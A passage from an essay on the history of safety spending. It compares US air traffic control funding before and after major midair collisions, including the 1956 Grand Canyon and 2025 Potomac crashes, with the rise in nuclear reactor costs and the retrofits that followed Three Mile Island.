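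Accidents throughout these years didn't lead to higher spending. In November 1949 a fighter plane hit an airliner approaching Washington National Airport, killing all 55 people on the airliner. Airway spending fell in each of the next two fiscal years. The FAA's chronology counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, and a later agency account, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, counts 80. Most involved small planes and killed few people, so hardly anyone outside aviation noticed.

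### Plans that existed before the crash

Federal officials began to change their minds in 1955. That January, a company-owned DC-3 collided with a small TWA airliner over Cincinnati, killing all 15 people on the two planes. Milner and Garonzik think that this collision, together with long delays at airports, showed the White House that the reassuring report had been wrong. If so, the planning that followed was itself partly a response to an accident.

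Other accounts point to air traffic growth and jets. That same month Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired Eisenhower's committee on government organization, complained to his brother that nobody had taken a good look at the country's future air transport problems, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*. TIME's *The Bird Watcher* describes the president wondering in the spring of 1955 whether the country was ready for jet transport. Eisenhower (1958), in *Special Message to the Congress*, gave faster aircraft, more daily flights and the arrival of jets as the original reasons for concern, and did not mention Cincinnati.

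The first study group, led by the investment banker William Barclay Harding, reported around the start of 1956 that the airspace was already overcrowded and that air traffic control was lagging far behind. It recommended that someone with a national reputation draw up a full plan. On February 10, 1956, Eisenhower gave the job to Edward Curtis, a retired general and an executive at Eastman Kodak.

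TIME's *The Shrinking Air* reports that the Civil Aeronautics Administration also proposed spending $916 million over five years, and that its head, Frederick Lee, blamed Congress for being shortsighted with money. By the spring of 1956 the agency had announced a network of long-range radars. There were up to half a dozen near misses a day. In February the director of the Flight Safety Foundation had warned that nothing worse could happen to aviation than a collision between two large airliners.

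### The Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart, bound for Kansas City and Chicago. Their routes crossed near the Grand Canyon, but the TWA plane was to fly at 19,000 feet and the United plane at 21,000. The TWA captain asked to climb to 21,000 feet. Controllers refused because of the United flight, but agreed when he asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds instead. This put him under visual flight rules, which made him responsible for seeing and avoiding other planes. The clouds were high enough that he climbed to 21,000 feet to stay above them.

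Controllers had told the TWA captain about the United flight, but nobody had told the United crew about his. By about 10:13, a controller in Salt Lake City had position reports from both crews showing that they were at the same altitude and due to reach the same line on the map at 10:31. Both planes were outside controlled airspace, so the rules didn't require the controller to warn the crews, and he didn't. The planes collided at about 10:31, killing all 128 people aboard. It was the deadliest airline accident until then.

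The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. The possible reasons it listed included clouds, the limits of human eyesight, pilots trying to give passengers a better view of the canyon, and too few facilities and staff in air traffic control.

### Which money came after the crash

The appropriation acts show a different sequence from the usual account, in which the crash caused federal spending to rise. The FAA's Mike Monroney Aeronautical Center writes that public outcry led to a $250 million investment. Milner and Garonzik say that before the crash, the Commerce secretary had thought $5 million ample for modernizing the airways.

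For fiscal 1956, the U.S. Congress's *Department of Commerce and Related Agencies Appropriation Act, 1956* (1955) provided $106.15 million to operate the airways and enforce safety rules, $16 million for new facilities and $1.05 million for development. The *Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1956* (1955) added $0.6 million for operations in August 1955. The total of $123.8 million matches the figure in Fischer and Kirk's series.

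On June 20, 1956, ten days before the collision, Eisenhower signed the *Department of Commerce and Related Agencies Appropriation Act, 1957* (1956). It gave the agency $126.8 million for operations, $40 million for facilities and $1.5 million for development. On July 31, a month after the collision, he signed the *Second Supplemental Appropriation Act, 1957* (1956), which added $10 million for operations and $35 million for facilities.

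| Airway appropriation | Amount ($ million) | Increase ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1956 | 123.8 | |
| Fiscal 1957, signed before the crash | 168.3 | 44.5 |
| Fiscal 1957, added after the crash | 213.3 | 45.0 |

So funding had begun to catch up before the crash. Congress had already voted almost exactly half of the first year's increase, and that half alone would have raised airway funding by 36 percent in a year when passenger-miles rose about 13 percent. After inflation, that is an elasticity of about 2.

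(Fischer and Kirk switch from one government source to another between 1956 and 1957, which could have created a false jump. It didn't. The acts give $213.3 million for fiscal 1957 and the new source gives $208.6 million.)

The agency's total appropriation rose 50 percent before the collision, from $131.4 million in fiscal 1955 to $197.3 million in fiscal 1956, but this is weaker evidence for the growth explanation than it looks. Airway spending rose by only $8.6 million that year. Most of the rest of the increase appears to have gone to airports, for which Congress voted larger grants in the summer of 1955. The turning point for air traffic control came in June 1956.

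Without the crash, Congress would almost certainly not have voted the second half of the money that July. TIME's *Sky View* reports that the radar network got top priority only after the disaster shocked Congress into adding the $35 million. But the money went into an existing plan. TIME's *Crash Program* describes the agency's new head, Charles Lowen, asking a House subcommittee for the rest of the funds for his five-year radar plan. Some of the $35 million would probably have arrived in 1957 or 1958 even without a crash.

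The main reason to give the crash more credit is what happened in the years that followed. Airway spending rose another 45 percent in fiscal 1958, and James Pyle, who took over after Lowen died, recalled that the agency had "a fantastic amount of catching up to do" and no trouble getting the money. The same department had kept the agency short of money a few years earlier, so good plans alone were clearly not enough to protect its budget. Without the crash, the June 1956 increase might have been a one-time gesture followed by more cuts, though I doubt it, mainly because of the jets.

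### Jets as a rival cause

Boeing flew the prototype of its 707 in July 1954. By the summer of 1956 the company had more than $500 million in advance orders, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1957* (1957) puts the industry's backlog of jet and turboprop airliners at over $2.5 billion. Officials in Washington could see roughly when these planes would arrive. Curtis pointed out in his final report that the control system was in most respects the one engineers had devised two decades earlier for the DC-3, which cruised at about 160 miles an hour. Jets would fly more than three times as fast, so two pilots closing on each other would have very little time to see each other. Curtis also expected takeoffs and landings to rise from 65 million in 1956 to 115 million in 1975.

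Radars take years to order and install, so if jets were the main cause of the increase, spending should have risen before they entered service. It did. The agency ordered 23 long-range radars in November 1956, almost two years before the first American jet service began in October 1958. But spending would also have risen after June 1956 if the crash were the main cause, so the later figures can't distinguish the two explanations. Only the June 1956 act can, and it supports the explanation that traffic and jets drove the increase.

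Spending to prepare for jets is hard to classify as a response to either growth or accidents. It counts as growth-led here because no jet airliner had yet crashed in American service. But the change in technology prompted it as much as the industry's size did, and an industry that had doubled with the same types of aircraft might not have received the money.

### The Federal Aviation Act

In an interim report in April 1957, Curtis called for a temporary Airways Modernization Board to develop a common system for civil and military flights. Congress created the board in August. In his final report, delivered on May 10, Curtis warned of "a crisis in the making" and called for a permanent, independent Federal Aviation Agency, because the Civil Aeronautics Administration couldn't write its own safety rules or settle disputes with the military over airspace.

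Eisenhower meant to send Congress a bill for the new agency in early 1959. Then, on April 21, 1958, an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, and on May 20 a military trainer hit an airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the next day. On June 13 Eisenhower told Congress that the Maryland collision had made the matter too urgent to wait, and he signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23.

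These two collisions brought the law forward by some months, but they didn't start the rise in spending. Airway spending rose 45 percent in fiscal 1958, which ended about six weeks after the second collision, and Congress had settled most of that year's budget the summer before. Spending rose another 17, 19 and 23 percent in the next three years. In December 1960 a jet and a propeller airliner collided over New York, killing 134 people, more than at the Grand Canyon. After the large increases of the previous years, airway spending fell 1 percent in fiscal 1962, the first full budget year after the New York collision, and rose 9 percent the next year.

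### The Potomac collision of 2025

Air traffic control later went through another long stretch of tight equipment budgets. The FAA's spending on facilities and equipment, which since 1970 has come from a trust fund that aviation taxes pay into, reached $2.4 billion in fiscal 1992. That is about $5.4 billion in 2024 dollars. For fiscal 2024 Congress appropriated $3.2 billion, plus $1 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law, while passenger numbers had roughly doubled. (The 1992 figure isn't an ideal to return to. Much of the money in those years went into an automation program that the FAA largely abandoned in 1994.)

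On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a regional jet that was about to land at Washington National, close to the site of the 1949 collision, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The FAA already had data showing the danger. In that data, the National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. A helicopter flying at the highest altitude its route allowed could pass 75 feet below a plane landing on one of the runways.

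In November 2023 an outside review team appointed by the FAA criticized inadequate funding, old technology and short staffing. In March 2024 the Biden administration asked Congress for $8 billion over five years to replace aging radars and control facilities, starting with $1 billion in fiscal 2025. GAO reported in September 2024 that the FAA rated 105 of its 138 air traffic control systems as unsustainable or potentially unsustainable. Congress had not approved the $8 billion when the aircraft collided in January 2025.

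In July 2025 Congress provided $12.5 billion for air traffic control, available until September 2029. This was about four times the regular annual equipment budget and one and a half times the 2024 request. The Trump administration's regular budget for fiscal 2026 also requested $450 million to start replacing radars. By the end of 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wanted roughly $20 billion more to finish the work.

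In 2025, as in 1956, officials had a costed plan that Congress had been slow to fund, and Congress provided the money within months of a collision that killed everyone aboard two aircraft. The collision was again only one cause of the new funding. In April 2025, controllers handling flights into Newark lost their radar and radio for up to 90 seconds, which led to weeks of delays and drew national attention to the old equipment, though no one was hurt.

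Most of the new money also had little to do with the cause of the 67 deaths. The largest sums were for telecommunications and radar, but the hazard at Washington National was a badly placed helicopter route. The FAA closed the relevant stretch in March 2025, at very little cost. An accident can raise spending on whatever plan is ready, even if that plan addresses a different danger.

### The risk per boarding

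Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has spent decades estimating the chance that an airline passenger who boards a flight will die in an accident or attack. His worldwide figures, the latest of which he published with Jan Reig Torra in 2024, show a steep decline:

| Period | Passenger death risk per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
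| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer by this measure in half a century, but the timing doesn't closely match rising safety budgets. FAA equipment spending fell by about a fifth between 1992 and 1998, even before adjusting for inflation, yet the worldwide risk halved between the decade around those years and the next one. Earlier spending may have helped, since radars bought in the 1980s were still working in the 1990s. Airlines, manufacturers and other governments also spent money on safety, including on collision-avoidance equipment in the cockpit. The figures are good evidence that the whole effort worked, but it is hard to infer from them how much any one part cost or contributed.

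Death rates are also slow to reflect a growing danger. The Potomac collision killed 60 airline passengers in a year when American airlines carried nearly a billion. Counting only that collision, the death rate was about 1 in 16 million, slightly lower than the recent world average. The death rate from collisions at Washington National was zero during the previous three years, when the 15,214 close encounters took place.

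## Nuclear safety costs that rose before any major accident

American reactors became several times more expensive during the 1970s, partly for safety reasons, and the rise was well under way before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. No reactor accident had harmed the American public by then, although an accident at an Army test reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961 and some fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966. Of the three industries, nuclear power is therefore the hardest to reconcile with the view that safety spending rises only after disasters.

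Utilities and their customers paid for most of the safety equipment in reactors, whereas Congress paid for the radars and controllers in air traffic control. The regulator's own resources fell far behind its workload.

### A regulator short of staff

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, partly because of a price war between manufacturers. In 1963 General Electric had offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, and Westinghouse responded with similar offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts before they stopped offering them.

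According to Walker and Wellock, the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent. Each employee therefore had nearly five times as much work. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

GAO audited the AEC's licensing in 1971 at the request of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. Its figures cover slightly different years and groups of staff, and they show a smaller but still large gap between the growth in applications and the growth in staff. Applications averaged 4.3 a year in fiscal 1960 to 1965 and 18.3 a year in fiscal 1966 to 1971. The number of professional regulatory staff hardly changed before fiscal 1967, then rose 92 percent by June 1971. In the two divisions that did most of the reviewing,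 it rose 171 percent. The AEC started adding staff late, and the applications were getting more complicated as well as more numerous.

In fiscal 1971 the AEC spent about $14 million of its $2.3 billion appropriation, or 0.6 percent, on regulation. This gives an idea of the agency's priorities, but it isn't the share that the nuclear power industry spent on safety, because most of the AEC's attention and resources went to nuclear weapons and to promoting commercial reactors (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

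The shortage affected the reviews themselves. The official in charge of reviewing reactor sites and radiation safety told GAO that his group wasn't examining some areas as thoroughly as he thought desirable. For one unproven piece of equipment for treating radioactive waste, his staff talked to the applicant and accepted its analysis instead of doing a full evaluation. Two of the four project leaders GAO asked said they had sometimes adjusted the depth of their reviews to fit the applicant's construction schedule. The AEC replied that the less thorough reviews concerned requirements that were still pending, and that its safety reviews had been fully adequate for the rules in force. GAO didn't identify any plant that was unsafe as a result.

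The AEC had also set up a division in 1967 to write safety standards, but in fiscal 1971 its staff spent only 20 percent of their time writing them and much of the rest helping with individual applications. By November 1971 they had issued 18 safety guides, and one official thought they needed 66 more. Without written standards, reviewers sent each applicant long lists of questions, as many as 177 in the first round. An AEC official who compiled the questions from 13 applications noticed that the lists kept getting longer. He suspected that applicants weren't learning from earlier cases, or that the staff's requests were "a moving target", or both.

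The AEC had kept early costs down by postponing safety decisions, and some of the later increase in utilities' costs came from making those decisions. The AEC licensed plants in two steps, and a utility could start building before the agency had settled every safety question about the design. An AEC research plan from 1970 listed 139 open questions about the standard type of reactor, 44 of them very urgent. If an answer was unfavorable, a utility might have to change a plant that was already half built.

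### Bigger reactors and the emergency cooling dispute

Manufacturers had operating experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less when they began selling designs of 800 to 1,100 megawatts. Between the Oyster Creek order in 1963 and that plant's start-up in 1969, the AEC issued permits for 38 larger reactors.

A bigger core gives off more decay heat, and manufacturers didn't enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In smaller plants, experts were confident that the building would hold the radioactivity even if the fuel melted through the reactor vessel. In October 1967 a task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge, reported that they could no longer be certain of this in larger plants. Protecting the public now depended on keeping the core from melting, and therefore on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if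 the normal coolant escapes through a broken pipe. Utilities also wanted to build closer to cities, so distance offered less protection if the equipment failed.

The AEC had little evidence that emergency cooling would work in a large reactor. It had planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out. But despite complaints from its own regulatory staff, it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. So during the industry's fastest growth, the government was moving money away from safety research on the reactors that utilities were buying.

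In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core, nine inches long instead of the usual twelve feet. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests didn't show that the real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations behind every license. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the White House budget office to plead for more money for safety research on existing reactor types, which he had never done before.

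The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 that in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce, which would force some plants to run at lower power. Critics called for a halt to licensing and the shutdown of the 11 plants then operating. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of technical critics founded in 1969, called the new rules vague and meaningless, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The agency opened public hearings in early 1972. They took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one.

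The emergency cooling rules count as growth-led spending, since no accident preceded them and the rush to larger reactors had created the problem. Growth in reactor size mattered at least as much here as growth in the number of reactors. An industry with five times as many small plants would have given regulators less reason to doubt the containment. The AEC acted quickly only after a surprising experiment, although its advisers had raised the problem five years earlier.

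### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, also raised costs. It required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss the environment at a licensing hearing only if a participant raised the subject. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court said the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act" and ruled against the agency.

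The agency itself now had to investigate every environmental aspect of a plant, even where the plant met other agencies' standards. James Schlesinger, who took over from Seaborg that summer, decided not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders that they should no longer expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles. Utilities with nearly finished plants protested that they faced long delays.

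Much of the money spent on meeting environmental objections did nothing to prevent reactor accidents. For example, reactors discharge a lot of warm water, which can harm fish. By 1971 most plants planned for inland waterways had cooling towers or ponds to deal with it, which made the plants more expensive.

The AEC's new radiation limits are a less clear case. In 1969 two scientists at one of its own laboratories, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, estimated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, it would cause 17,000 more cases of cancer a year. Most radiation experts thought this greatly exaggerated the danger, partly because the limit was set for someone standing at a plant's fence, and the whole population could never receive that much. The AEC nevertheless proposed in June 1971 to cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold. In 1968 most plants had released less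 than 3 percent of the old limit for liquids and less than 1 percent of the limit for gases, so their actual releases would fall by far less than a hundredfold.

Opponents contested more and more license applications. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) credits new citizens' groups and ambitious politicians with breaking up the alliance of utilities, the AEC and the congressional committee that had controlled nuclear policy. Opponents caused some delays, but utilities also postponed plants themselves because of weak demand or trouble with financing, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a report by social scientists at Caltech.

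In 1974 Congress voted to split the AEC and create the NRC. President Nixon had wanted a new agency partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo. But the NRC's commissioners, unlike the AEC's, did not have to promote reactors, so they had less reason to overrule the safety staff. The number of regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to Komanoff's count in AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*.

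Some of this growth followed a near miss. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. But in 1971 the AEC official had already wanted 66 more safety guides and about 30 more guides on what information to submit. Together these would have accounted for most of the increase by 1978, so the NRC was probably mostly working through a backlog its predecessor had known about for years.

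### Komanoff's regression

Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, went further and argued that the growth of the nuclear industry had itself driven up the cost of reactors. His book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) uses the costs that utilities reported for 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978, with a total capacity of 39,265 megawatts. He removed inflation and interest paid during construction, then used a regression to estimate how much each of several factors contributed to the cost. According to *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* (Phung, 1987), these factors included the reactor's size, its location, the companies that designed and supplied it, and the total nuclear capacity built so far.

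Komanoff found that cost rose with a reactor's capacity to the power of 0.8. A reactor twice as large therefore cost only about 1.7 times as much, which should have made the big new plants cheaper per kilowatt. They weren't, because costs also rose with the size of the whole nuclear sector. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, puts the average increase since the early 1970s at 14 percent a year after inflation. If that rate held from 1971 to 1978, the cost of a plant rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level. American nuclear capacity grew between five and six times over the same years, so each doubling of the industry went with a rise of roughly 45 percent in the cost of a plant. (This is a rough calculation that ignores the other factors in his regression.)

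He attributes the rising costs to regulators tightening standards so that total risk wouldn't rise with the number of plants. That policy applies Weinberg's and Lundberg's arithmetic. If utilities pay for safety separately at each reactor, and doubling that spending halves the reactor's risk, then having six times as many reactors would require six times the safety spending on each to keep total risk constant. The cost of a whole plant would rise by less, since much of it has nothing to do with safety.

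I think Komanoff was right that growth led to stricter rules but probably overstated how far regulators were aiming at a fixed total risk. There is some evidence that they were. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a large study of reactor accidents, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, which estimated the combined risk from 100 plants. But its final report in 1975 concluded that the risk was very small compared with fires or dam failures, which gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules. Walker and Wellock mostly describe officials worrying about larger cores, failed tests and unanswered technical questions.

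Phung objected that Komanoff left out the cost of retrofits to earlier plants, which would have made those plants more expensive and the increase less steep. Phung also saw no engineering reason for a plant to cost more because others already exist, unless society turns against a technology once it passes a certain size. Weinberg's arithmetic does supply a regulatory reason for the cost of a plant to rise with the number of plants.

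Nuclear capacity rose every year, so almost anything else that rose every year would fit the data about as well. Environmentalism, distrust of government and knowledge of what could go wrong in a reactor all grew during the 1970s, and a sample of 46 reactors over seven years isn't enough to separate their effects from that of the industry's size. Phung acknowledged that costs had risen with capacity, or simply with time, and attributed this to regulation.

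Coal plants offer a partial check on how much of the cost increase was specific to nuclear power, since their builders faced much the same labor markets and public mood. Phung's *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs* criticizes nuclear power's critics for ignoring rising costs throughout the economy. Yet Komanoff found that a nuclear plant cost 1.05 times as much to build as a coal plant in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978, even counting the coal plants' new pollution controls. If nuclear costs rose to 2.5 times their earlier level, coal costs must have risen to about 1.75 times theirs. So roughly half of the nuclear increase was beyond the increase for coal plants.

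### How much of the rise came from safety rules

General Electric and Westinghouse sold their first large plants at a loss, so comparisons that begin with those plants exaggerate the later rise in costs. Costs were also rising before most of the new rules existed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a March 1968 AEC report that put the increase over the previous year at 15 to 20 percent, of which labor and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points. The Caltech report links the increases before 1970 to bottlenecks among builders, suppliers and the regulator.

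Even the Department of Energy, which promoted nuclear power, attributed the rising costs of the 1970s primarily to added safety and environmental rules. Its *SPS And 6 Alternative Technologies* (1981) estimates that real costs rose about 10 percent a year early in the decade and about 7 percent a year later. Komanoff blamed both stricter safety requirements, which enlarged projects during construction, and managers who couldn't cope with the changes. He emphasizes management more in his recent work. He now supports building reactors, and in *Nuclear Power* (Komanoff 2026) he blames the extreme cost of the newest American plant, Vogtle in Georgia, on its owner's incompetence.

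In 2020, a team at MIT broke down the cost of reactors item by item and linked a smaller share of the increase, about a third, to safety rules. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings on the site. But the two categories overlap, because a stricter rule can mean that more engineers check drawings and that workers stand idle while they wait for an inspector, so a third is probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

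Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight construction costs, which exclude interest, for reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, these costs nearly tripled, rising about 23 percent a year. They rose more slowly, by 5 to 10 percent a year, among reactors still under construction at the time of the accident.

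The accident certainly added costs, but comparing the median costs of reactors finished before and after it doesn't show how much. AEI points out that, in the same data, the later median was 2.8 times the earlier one, and attributes this to applying new safety requirements to half-built plants. But the typical later reactor came into service about eleven years after the typical earlier one, and costs rising 10 percent a year would reach 2.8 times their starting level in that time without an accident.

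Lovering and her coauthors did not estimate what percentage of the cost increases came from safety rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of their work, lists several things that seem to keep costs down, such as stable regulation, standard designs and building several reactors at one site. It notes that the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, which entered service in 1983, took only six years to build and cost a relatively competitive $3,100 per kilowatt. Strict rules alone therefore didn't make a plant ruinously expensive.

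Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that leaving out interest hides the cost of long construction, which is a large part of what went wrong. Gilbert and colleagues made a similar point about overruns and financial risk in a second reply. Neither way of counting measures safety spending well, because overnight costs leave out the interest a utility paid while it waited for a safety review, and full costs include that interest even though the waiting itself made nobody safer.

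All of these studies attribute some of the rise in costs to safety rules. Because the number of reactors was also rising, any increase in safety spending per reactor means that total safety spending grew faster than the number of reactors, which is a spending elasticity above 1. Nuclear power reached that level before any major accident. In the simple model of a company buying safety unit by unit, the profit motive alone would not have raised spending that fast.

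### What the extra money bought

A more expensive reactor isn't necessarily a safer one. When a new rule takes effect halfway through construction, a utility may have to pay for a pipe and then pay again to replace it, though only the replacement adds any safety. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* points out that extra equipment can even do harm, because safety systems may interfere with each other. The same article argues that regulators who can't measure a plant's overall risk tend to favor detailed requirements, because they can point to those as evidence of action.

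Regulators had doubts about how much more safety was worth adding. In GAO's 1978 audit of licensing, *Need for Additional Improvements*, almost 97 percent of the NRC's reviewers considered plant designs adequate or more conservative than necessary. Reviewers may be inclined to think well of the designs they approve, but they could also see the technical details better than outsiders. *Nuclear regulation*, an evaluation of the regulatory system, concludes that the industry had not achieved its level of safety cost-effectively. It attributes this to officials avoiding hard decisions about acceptable risk and to unclear responsibility for safety.

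The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was the clearest sign that the safety spending had been partly misdirected. The emergency cooling hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but at Three Mile Island a small valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency water to a trickle.

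## Retrofits ordered after accidents in reactors and aircraft

The accident at Three Mile Island melted about half of the reactor's core, but the containment building held. Fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, according to Walker and Wellock. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. Even so, the owners of every other American reactor had to retrofit their plants. Such retrofits are the clearest form of spending prompted by accidents.

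### From the accident to the bill

After an accident, investigators list the defects they found. A regulator then orders operators to fix some of them by set deadlines, at the operators' expense.

After Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny. It reported six months later that the NRC and the industry had focused on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. The control room instruments had not clearly shown the operators that the reactor was losing coolant. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

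The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued an action plan in 1980 in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plants had to improve their instruments, modify parts of their cooling systems and train operators better. The NRC also stationed at least two inspectors at each site and required an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles. It issued no full-power operating license between the accident and August 1980.

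A safety order can't work if the equipment it requires is unavailable or can't be maintained. According to the FAA's chronology, the Civil Aeronautics Board required airlines to carry flight recorders from 1941, but dropped the rule in 1944 because wartime shortages made the devices impossible to maintain. It issued a second rule in 1947, then withdrew it one day before it was due to take effect because no reliable recorder was available. The third attempt, in 1957, succeeded.

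### Why a retrofit costs more

Three things make a retrofit expensive: the work is harder, the plant may have to stop earning, and fewer years remain in which to benefit. The cost for each year of protection is:

(equipment + installation + lost output) / remaining years of operation

Suppose a safety system costs $10 million in a new reactor with a 40-year license, or $250,000 per year of protection. Twenty years later, the same system might cost $15 million, because workers have to cut into finished walls and take turns in radioactive areas to limit their doses. If the work also keeps the reactor shut for ten extra days, the owner has to buy power elsewhere. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, put this at about $1 million a day for a large reactor. The total is now $25 million over 20 years, or $1.25 million a year, which is five times as much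 for the same protection. (The equipment and installation costs are invented.)

Retrofitting also takes away much of the saving from a shared design. American utilities had mostly built their plants one at a time, with different engineering firms, so each plant needed its own drawings and its own fix. Owners paid reactor by reactor for design work that a manufacturer could have done once.

Regulators order retrofits because most of the risk is in existing plants and aircraft. A rule that covers only new airliners may take 25 years or more to reach the whole fleet.

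### What Three Mile Island cost other plants

The most detailed bills appear in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis of the Role of Regulation in the Escalation of Capital Additions* (1989). Its consultants went through the project records of two utilities, which they promised not to name. Capital additions are major repairs and modifications to a plant that is already operating. Two of the plants had records for the full ten years from 1978 to 1987:

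| Capital additions, 1978–87 (1982 dollars per kilowatt) | Plant with one pressurized-water reactor | Plant with two boiling-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Required because of Three Mile Island | 55 | 72 |
| Required by other regulations | 114 | 147 |
| Chosen by the owner | 323 | 116 |
| Total | 491 | 335 |

For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the retrofits ordered after Three Mile Island cost $55 million to $72 million in 1982 dollars. The first plant's largest purchases were a data system for emergencies, at $13.5 million, and instruments that would keep working after an accident, at $10.3 million. Each cost much less than an ordinary repair for which the same owner paid $89 million, the replacement of three steam generators whose tubes had deteriorated.

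The Browns Ferry fire of 1975 also led to costly orders. Fire protection cost the first plant $11.6 million and the second almost $40 million, more than the second plant spent on any single project linked to Three Mile Island.

At both plants, about 70 percent of the spending on retrofits ordered after Three Mile Island came between 1984 and 1987, five to eight years after the accident. A comparison of the 1978 and 1981 budgets would not have shown most of it.

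Four plants are too few to represent the industry, but the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Costs* (1995) covers almost all large American reactors. The agency is the statistical arm of the Department of Energy. Its figures are in 1993 dollars per kilowatt and exclude fuel:

| Year | Operation and maintenance | Capital additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 22 | 12 |
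| 1978 | 34 | 20 |
| 1980 | 53 | 35 |
| 1984 | 79 | 62 |
| 1988 | 92 | 38 |
| 1993 | 96 | 29 |

Operating costs were already rising 11 percent a year before the Three Mile Island accident. If they had kept rising at that rate from 1978, they would have reached about $65 by 1984, compared with the actual $79. So roughly two-thirds of the increase over those six years could have come from the earlier trend.

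The timing of capital additions fits the accident better. They rose from an average of $17 a year in 1974 to 1978 to $46 in 1980 to 1984, then fell as owners finished the work. But several unusually large projects raised the 1984 peak, and the case studies suggest some of these were repairs, such as new steam generators.

The agency also tried to separate the causes statistically. It estimated that NRC rules added about $7.50 per kilowatt to operating costs every year from 1975 to 1987. The net increase was smaller, at $5, because other factors lowered costs. The estimate has the same weakness as Komanoff's, since the measure it used to represent the rules rose steadily with time.

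Lost output may have cost as much as the equipment. Rust and Rothwell report that NRC shutdowns removed 12 percent of the industry's capacity in 1979. The typical refueling outage grew from 8.3 weeks between 1974 and 1978 to 14.7 weeks in 1983, which the industry blamed mainly on extra inspections and maintenance. At $1 million a day, the extra 45 days cost a large reactor about $45 million per refueling.

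Rust and Rothwell inferred from the way utilities ran their reactors that existing plants had lost over 90 percent of their expected future profits. That loss can't all be attributed to safety spending, because state regulators had also become less willing to let utilities pass their costs on to customers, and competing fuels had become cheaper.

The NRC's budget grew much less than plants' operating costs. Congress authorized $333 million for fiscal 1979 and $485 million for fiscal 1982, but prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real increase was under 10 percent. Plants' operating costs rose 56 percent after inflation over roughly the same years.

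### The industry's own inspectors

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and within about a year every company operating or building a reactor had joined. INPO inspects plants, accredits training programs and circulates reports of equipment failures. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million, or roughly half a million dollars for each operating reactor.

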